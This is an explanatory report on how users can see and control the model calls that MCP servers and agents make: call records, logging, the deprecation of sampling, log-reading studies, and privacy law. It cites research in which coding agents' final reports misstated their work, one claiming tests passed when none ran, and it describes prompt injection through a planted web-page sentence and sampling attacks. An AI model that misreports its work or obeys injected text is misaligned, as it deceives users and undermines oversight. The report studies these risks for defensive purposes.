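| Model | The model's name and its provider | Which model, at what cost? |
| Tokens and cost | 800 in, 40 out; 0.3 cents | Which model, at what cost? |
| Response | A tool call: search the glossary for "TSH" | What came back? |
| Recipients | The provider received the prompt; the server received the response | Who has the text now? |

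The user could open the prompt and the attached context to read them in full. All 36 calls could also fit on one line:

*Note-taking server: 36 model calls on 12 files, 48,000 tokens in and 3,360 out, 19 cents, all allowed by your rule of 3 March.*

The output figure assumes 24 tool calls of 40 tokens each and 12 summaries of 200 tokens each. The request that merges the summaries would be a 37th call.

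Developers are most likely to leave out the permission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts on AI agents, such as benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. It argues that a user can know an agent called an outside service without knowing who authorised the call. In the example, a record without the permission would show the user that the letter went out, but not which rule to delete.

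Each entry must show the prompt the host sent. It should also show the server's original request, since the host or the user may have changed it. The record should include refused requests too, because a server that asks for the same letter three times in different words looks much more suspicious when the requests are listed together than when they appear in three separate approval prompts.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' work, proposes that records of tool calls include whatever uses the output next. If records of model calls did the same, the entry for the letter's final summary would link to the merge request. A user who found a dosage in the merged summary could then follow the link back to file 10, but could not trace it beyond the server.

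### What the user can do afterwards

This entry lets the user see that the letter went to a model provider, trace the call to the note-taking server, and revoke the rule that allowed it. They can also dispute the charge, although few people would do so for 0.3 cents.

The user can't get the doctor's letter back. They can ask the provider to delete it, but they can't use the record to check whether it did. Early discovery still helps with some kinds of text. If file 10 had contained a password, the user could change it, making the leaked copy useless. They can't change a diagnosis, so in this case the record only helps them prevent another leak.

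### Logs for developers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a logging feature that carried a server's diagnostic messages to the host. This feature is easy to mistake for a record of model calls. In an example from MCP's *Logging* rules, a server reports a failed database connection. Each message has one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency". Since MCP's first revision, hosts have been free to display these messages however they like.

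The server controls what gets logged, so it can make 36 sampling requests without reporting any of them. The rules also say that log messages MUST NOT contain personal identifying information, so a server that follows them couldn't have logged the full text of the doctor's letter, even if it reported every request.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated logging and sampling, and the protocol's registry lists both as eligible for removal in the first revision on or after 28 July 2027. Nothing inside the protocol replaces logging. The maintainers direct developers of local servers to standard error, the text stream programs use for error messages, and recommend OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. Both are mainly for helping developers find faults, and ordinary users would rarely look at either.

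OpenTelemetry does at least cover model calls. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out what software should record about each one:

| Part of a call record | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Provider | Required |
| Model requested, conversation | Required when available |
| Tokens in and out | Recommended |
| Prompt, system prompt, response | Opt-in |
| Requesting component, permission, price | No dedicated field |

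Prompt content is therefore optional and left out by default. The default record of call 28 would show that 800 tokens went to a provider, but not that they contained a medical letter. This makes sense for a developer who collects data from thousands of people, since the conventions warn that prompts and responses are likely to include personal data. But it doesn't suit a record that belongs to the user, who already has the letter and needs to know where it went.

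OpenTelemetry notes that even the provider field may differ from the actual provider, because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other companies' models. A developer could add the missing fields, but different hosts would probably name them differently. The conventions were still in development in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry had moved them to a separate repository by June.

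### How well people read agent logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary log. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when the cart contained two.

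The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and process is mostly what a flowchart shows.

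For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result with a visual display. Its 20 participants answered questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions, and they understood the excerpts and located errors more effectively with the display than with the native log of OpenCode, a coding agent. However, participants who were asked where an error occurred could infer that there was one, while a user who opens a call record after a successful summary has no such hint.

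Neither project studied records of model calls, which may be easier to read because they repeat the same short instruction. The checklist result suggests that a host should organise the record around what the user asked for and excluded, because a chronological list would make the process look reasonable even if it went against the user's request. For example, the host could put "1 of 12 files contains medical information" above the list of calls.

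### Reading a sample

Many users won't read 36 entries, given that about two in five developers in the survey described earlier sometimes abandon or skip an agent's trace. They might read a few. Three of the 36 calls contain the doctor's letter, and if the user opens six entries at random, the chance that at least one of them is improper is:

1 − (33/36 × 32/35 × 31/34 × 30/33 × 29/32 × 28/31) ≈ 43%

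| Entries read at random | Chance of meeting an improper call |
|---|---|
| 6 | 43% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 19 | 90% |

A user who sees an improper call also has to recognise that it is improper. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, the 43% falls to 23%.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find this letter. All three improper calls concern the same file, and the first prompt for each file contains its full text. The user could therefore be certain to find the letter by reading only the first prompt for each file, which takes 30 minutes at the reading speed assumed earlier. Reading six random prompts takes about 25 minutes and could miss it. If the file names are accurate, the user could spot the letter in seconds by scanning the 12 names.

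Random checks work better against a server that makes improper calls repeatedly. If three of the 36 calls in each task are improper and the user reads six at random after each task, the chance of reading at least one improper call over five tasks is 94%, but the server will have made 15 by then.

### Summaries, alerts and audits

A host can produce the one-line summary by adding up the entries, so it is as reliable as they are. A summary written by a model is less reliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of what the agents did, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions. On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the actions.

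Low coverage is partly unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. Inaccurate claims are more worrying. In one session, an agent reported that all tests had passed when it hadn't run any. When agents departed from their stated plans, their messages tended to match the plan more closely than the work they did. The researchers used a language model to match many of the claims to actions, and a manual check showed that it matched them too readily, so the true coverage may be lower than 9.4%.

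A model might write "I summarised all 12 files in your folder", which is accurate but omits everything the user would object to. If the model read the full record to write its summary, it would process the sentence planted in the saved web page a second time.

Alerts save the user from having to check the records. An alert on unusual volume would catch a server that normally makes 36 calls for a folder and suddenly makes 300, perhaps because someone is using the user's quota for other work. It would miss the letter, because leaving out file 10 would have meant 33 calls instead of 36, and a host that alerted users to differences that small would do so constantly.

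An alert based on content could catch the letter, but the host needs to predict what this user would want to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of this kind of prediction for coding agents. The test takes sessions in which a real user objected to something the agent had done, hides the objection, and checks whether a monitor can identify the decision that needed the user's confirmation. Many content alerts would also bring back approval fatigue, although responding late to an alert doesn't delay the work.

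An outside auditor can read more than the user and has no reason to hurry. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep records that link technical events to approvals and reveal tampering. A common way to detect tampering is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that changing or deleting an old entry creates a mismatch. This exposes changes made after the host writes an entry, but not entries that were false when written.

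An audit makes sense for a company with thousands of calls a day. The auditor could find calls that broke a rule by comparing components, costs and permissions, without opening any prompts. Sending the letter broke no rule, because "Always allow" permitted it. To object, the auditor would have to read the letter, which would give one more stranger access to it, and guess that the user hadn't wanted to send it. For an individual, an audit would also cost far more than the 19 cents at issue.

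### Who should keep the record, and for how long

The host is best placed to record sampling calls because it makes them itself and relies on the server only for the file labels in each entry. When a server uses its own key, any record comes from the server, which can omit or misreport calls, and the user has no other source to check it against.

A dishonest or faulty host could also produce a false record. Users who pay by the token can find missing calls by comparing the record's totals with the provider's bill, but this would not reveal a false entry about who requested a call.

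A full record also duplicates the private text it is meant to protect. For the 36 calls, it would contain three copies of the doctor's letter, or one if the host stores only new text. Any copy would remain after the user deletes the letter from the folder. The record should therefore stay on the user's device by default, encrypted and outside any folder that components can read. If components could read it, the note-taking server could collect prompts that other servers had sent.

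Two months is probably long enough to keep the full text of a call, since the user will have received a monthly bill by then and had time to question it. The host could keep the component, permission, file names, tokens and cost for a year, because they take up little space and reveal less. File names can still be revealing, and the user should be able to delete any entry early. An employer that runs the host may need to keep records longer, but those records also show what its staff were working on.

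### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able, throughout its lifetime, to automatically record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match.

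The May 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different rule.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III to comply from 2 December 2027, and systems that fall under EU product-safety law to comply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

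An ordinary plug-in usually falls outside both groups. *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide to the amendment, lists the areas Annex III covers, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. Summarising notes isn't among them. The product route mostly concerns AI that performs a safety function, and under the European Union's amendment, user assistance, automation or convenience alone doesn't count as one. The duty to keep logs also doesn't apply to people who use AI privately, because the Act's definition of a deployer, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, excludes personal, non-professional activity.

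The same note-taking server could fall within the rules if an employer used it to rank job applicants. The employer would then have to keep the logs, but neither article gives individual users a right to read the logs or requires the logs to contain full prompts.

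## When the component calls a model of its own

A host can record and control only the model calls that pass through it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now advises servers that need a model to call a provider directly, so more calls will probably happen out of the host's sight. This advice comes from SEP-2577, the proposal that deprecated sampling. (A SEP is a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the formal way to change MCP.)

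### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

The idea came up at a meeting of MCP's core contributors, and Van Gent turned it into a formal proposal on 14 April 2026. The proposal also covered logging and roots, a feature that tells a server which folders to work in. The contributors picked these three because they had few users relative to their complexity. According to mcpkit's *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, the notes of an independent software kit, the maintainers included the proposal in the release candidate, whose contents they fixed on 21 May. It took effect with the revision of 28 July.

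Van Gent argues that few hosts had adopted sampling since its release in November 2024, and that supporting it correctly takes a lot of work. A host has to provide human approval, a way to choose models, security precautions and, since November 2025, support for tool loops. Servers can avoid all this by calling a provider's API.

The proposal counts human approval as a burden, though it is the step that gave users control. MCP's sampling rules only ever recommended approval, so a host could have supported sampling without it. Developers who followed the recommendation did face extra work.

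Low adoption is also weak evidence that users didn't want that control, because most of them never had the chance to try it. In *The Lowest Common Denominator Trap*, Azzam (2025) names Copilot in VS Code and the coding agent Amp as almost the only hosts that supported sampling in September 2025. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did not. Azzam describes a standoff in which host developers saw no servers using the feature and server developers saw no hosts supporting it.

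MCP could drop sampling as early as 28 July 2027, but not automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol registry, the core maintainers will decide, and Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) says removal will require a separate proposal. Even after removal, a host and a server can still use sampling if both support an older revision. Van Gent decided against immediate removal because people still use the feature, and against making it an optional extension because existing software kits would be hard to adapt.

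A year's notice is long by MCP's past standards. According to Model Context Protocol's *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*, the maintainers added message batching in March 2025 and removed it that June with no deprecation period.

Many developers may stop using sampling well before 2027. The Model Context Protocol's guide for its TypeScript kit warns that the old sampling function fails on connections that use the July 2026 rules. A developer can rewrite the tool to use the new form of sampling, which is itself deprecated, or call a provider directly. The guide recommends calling the provider directly, which it says changes only one line of the tool's code.

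### The 12 files on the new route

Suppose the developer of the note-taking server takes this advice. The user asks for a summary of the project folder, and this happens:

1. The user's model responds with a call to the server's summarising tool, which contains the name of the folder.
2. The host asks the user to approve the tool call, if it asks at all.
3. The server opens the folder and sends each of the 12 files to a model provider, using its own key.
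4. The server makes a 13th model call to merge the summaries.
5. The server returns the merged summary, and the host adds it to the conversation.

The host handles one request and one result, and would do the same if the server used two rounds of tools per file and made 37 model calls. The approval prompt may show only the tool and folder names, so a user could approve the request without realising that another company will receive the doctor's letter.

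The table compares this with sampling in a host that offers both of the recommended reviews, which is the best case for sampling:

| Question | Sampling with both reviews | The server's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the call happen? | The user can refuse any of the 13 calls | The user can refuse the tool call, and the server decides on every model call after that |
| What text goes to the model? | The user can read each prompt and delete the letter | The user can only keep the letter away from the server beforehand |
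| Which model, at what cost? | The host picks, and the user pays | The server picks, and its operator pays |
| What comes back to the component? | The user can change each response before the server gets it | The server gets every response directly |
| Can the user find out? | The host can keep a record of each call | The user depends on what the operator discloses |

The user does benefit on cost, because a poorly designed server can no longer use up their quota through sampling. The server's operator now pays for the calls and so has a reason to choose a cheaper model.

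The cheaper model may not be one the user would have picked, though. The blog post *MCP sampling when your tools need to think* describes a server that runs a debate using 19 model calls, all made through the user's connection. If the user switches to a Llama model on their own computer, the server's calls switch too. If the server called a provider itself instead, someone who runs a local model to keep their medical letters on their own computer would lose that protection.

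A tool's design can give some visibility back. The example tool in the TypeScript guide takes the text to summarise as its input, instead of the name of a folder. A host that asks for approval can then show the user everything the server is about to receive. But the user's model has to write out the files in its tool calls, which at the illustrative price used earlier costs:

12 × 800 tokens × $15/1,000,000 ≈ $0.14

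That is more than the 8 cents the first 12 sampling calls could cost. The user's model also has to read the letter to copy it, so if the user approves, two providers receive the letter.

Servers that run on the user's own computer are a partial exception. A developer can't safely ship a secret key with the software, because any user could copy it, so these servers often require users to supply their own. The user then pays again, but at least knows which provider has the account and can check its bill. The host still has no access to the prompts.

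### Testing the security claim

The proposal's discussion of security ends with "No new security concerns are introduced by deprecation." This is literally true, because a deprecation notice doesn't change what any software does. But Van Gent also credits deprecation with the benefits of removing sampling. If those benefits count, so should the risks of whatever servers do instead of sampling.

Avoiding sampling protects the user, because without it a server can't write prompts for the user's model or ask the host to add context from other servers. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, reports that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented attacks that use sampling, including some that increased the user's token consumption. This account is second-hand, but the attacks follow fairly directly from what sampling allows.

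Prompt injection is still possible after the removal. A sentence planted in the saved web page can affect the summary that reaches the user's model, but the first model to read that sentence now runs on the server's side. If the server has given that model tools, the host can't see or stop what it does with them.

Most users also had little control to lose. By September 2025, FastMCP, a popular kit for building MCP servers, let a server make its own model call whenever the host didn't support sampling. Azzam announced this as a way to make servers work everywhere. It also meant that, depending on the host, the same tool could require one user's approval but send another user's files to a provider without telling them. Few hosts supported sampling, so most users were already in the second position before the proposal made it official.

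Nor did sampling ever restrain a dishonest server, which kept its own copy of anything the user deleted from a prompt.

The proposal makes a difference when servers are honest. Sampling let a well-meaning developer use a model without involving another company. DocuMCP's *Removal of Server-Side LLM Dependency in Favor of MCP Sampling* records a project that wanted this. Its developers removed about 1,378 lines of code, including their own connections to model providers, and listed "No automatic data egress to third-party LLM providers" among the benefits. They gave up some features and told users who needed them to build a workflow in the host or wait for a version based on sampling. MCP now advises developers to connect to model providers directly instead.

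A user with five servers that each call a different provider has five more companies handling their text, each with its own terms on storage and training. In *Beyond Tools and Resources*, conference slides in favour of sampling, Vaz objects that calls inside a server happen "silently" and that users can't see, edit or reject what the model receives. Vaz also lists drawbacks of sampling, including approval delays and the server's inability to count on a particular model.

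Published reactions to the proposal have mostly been about developers. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, welcomes the deprecation but says that direct calls may make servers less portable and harder to run across several providers. noze's company blog post *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) points out that whoever builds the server now needs a contract with a provider and has to pay for the tokens. Neither mentions that the user can no longer see the prompt.

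The proposal's claim therefore holds for the host but not for the user's files. Deprecation removes a risky way for components to reach the user's model, but the recommended replacement adds a recipient that the user may never hear about. Most people lose little, because their host never offered them a review. People whose host did offer one lose more, as does anyone who hoped that more hosts would.

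The migration advice also omits the option of returning the text, which would often be better. This option suits a single summary more than a long loop with tools, but it sends the doctor's letter only to the provider the user already has.

### Control over the release of data

When the server calls its own model, the user's last decision is whether to let the server have the data. Instead of deciding about each prompt, the user has to decide about the whole folder before the server opens it. To do that, they need to know that the letter is in the folder, that the server will use a model, and which company runs that model. The host may be unable to tell them any of this.

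The simplest precaution is to keep the letter in a folder that the server can't open. If the server runs on the user's own computer, a sandbox such as the one in VS Code can also restrict which network addresses the server can reach. Blocking the model provider's address stops the model call even if the server's developer is dishonest, unless the server can send the text through another address. The user has no comparable control over a server on someone else's machine, because the files have already left the user's computer by the time the server calls a model.

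An honest developer can have the server ask the user before it calls its own model. MCP's July revision keeps elicitation, a feature that lets a server put a question to the user through the host during a tool call. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the database company Supabase says it plans to use elicitation to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The note-taking server could use it to name its model provider, list the 12 files and let the user untick the letter.

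This would restore much of what the first sampling review offered, and the user would answer one question instead of 13. But the server writes the question, and the host can't check whether the answer is true or whether the server respects it. MCP doesn't require a server to ask before it calls a model, so the remaining pressure on the operator comes from outside the protocol.

### What data protection law requires

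The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data, including when they use AI privately. It exempts an individual's purely personal activities, so users have no duties under it when they summarise their own notes. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for those activities, such as the operator of a note-taking server.

The operator's duties to the user depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the operator serves private individuals and chooses to send their files to a model provider, it is probably a controller. The provider is its processor as long as it uses the text only on the operator's instructions, and the two need a contract that sets this limit. If the provider also uses the text for its own purposes,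 such as training its models, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal basis.

At work, the employer is usually the controller, the operator its processor, and the model provider a further processor. The operator then needs the employer's written authorisation before it brings in the provider. The authorisation can be general, but the operator must tell the employer about any change of provider and give it a chance to object. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to letting someone approve the recipient of a model call. But the employer makes the decision, and the person whose letter is in the folder may not hear of it.

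Consent is one of six legal bases under the GDPR, so not every model call requires it. An operator could argue that it has to process the notes to deliver a summary the user asked for. The doctor's letter is different because the law prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. For a note-taking service, the obvious exception is explicit consent.

A click on "Allow" for a tool call would be poor evidence of consent. Consent has to be specific and informed, and the controller has to be able to prove that the person gave it. If an approval prompt shows only the name of a tool and a folder, the person can't tell from it that health data or another company is involved. The host shows the prompt, so the operator may not know whether anyone saw it. The operator would do better to ask through its own sign-up process or through elicitation. It also may not know that a file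 contains health data until something has read it.

A controller has to tell people what it does with their data and who receives it, but it may name categories of recipients instead of companies, so the privacy policy might list only "AI service providers". Users can find out more by requesting access to their data. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person who makes such a request is entitled to know the actual recipients, unless the controller can't identify them or can show that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The controller normally has a month to reply. The user would then learn which company received the letter, which the host could never have told them, but only after the letter had been sent.

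National data protection authorities enforce these rules, and the most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They usually act on complaints or reported breaches, and don't inspect servers before release. Italy's authority fined Luka, the company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million in 2025, partly because of problems with its legal basis and privacy notice. The case shows regulators will apply these duties to AI products. But people knew they were using Luka's chatbot, and a plug-in that quietly forwards files to a model provider is much harder to notice and complain about.

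### What Apple and the directories require

Since November 2025, Apple's App Review Guidelines have required apps to disclose clearly where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. If the note-taking service has an iPhone app that sends notes to an outside model provider, the app must tell users and get their permission before sending them. This applies even though the GDPR would let the operator rely on a legal basis other than consent for most of the notes.

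Apple reviews apps before allowing them into its App Store, and can reject them or remove them later. A reviewer can check that the app asks for permission, but can't easily see what the developer's servers do with the notes. Apple doesn't normally publish individual rejections, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies the rule.

The rule also applies only to apps. If the user connects the same service's MCP server to a chat application on a laptop, the server doesn't go through App Review. Where the rule does apply, one permission can cover every later call. The user learns that a model provider is involved, but the permission doesn't help them keep one letter out of those calls.

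The rules for connector directories come closer to covering MCP servers themselves. Anthropic lists more than 950 in its directory for Claude. In 2025, its directory policy required servers that collect user data or connect to a remote service to link to a privacy policy explaining what data they collect, how they use it and how long they keep it. It also limited servers to the data they needed for their function. OpenAI's rules for apps in ChatGPT included similar requirements at the end of that year.

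Read carefully, these rules would prohibit the note-taking server from uploading the whole folder when the user asked about one file. They offer less protection when the user asked about the whole folder, because the server then needs all 12 files to perform its function. A privacy policy that mentioned "AI service providers" would probably meet the directory's requirements and might also meet the GDPR's rule on notice.

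Anthropic and OpenAI review submissions and can remove a listing, which gives operators a commercial reason to comply. Like Apple, they can test how a server behaves at the host's end but have to rely on the operator's account of what happens behind it. Users can also connect unlisted servers by entering a web address or installing the software themselves. In that case nobody has checked whether the server has a privacy policy or what the policy contains.
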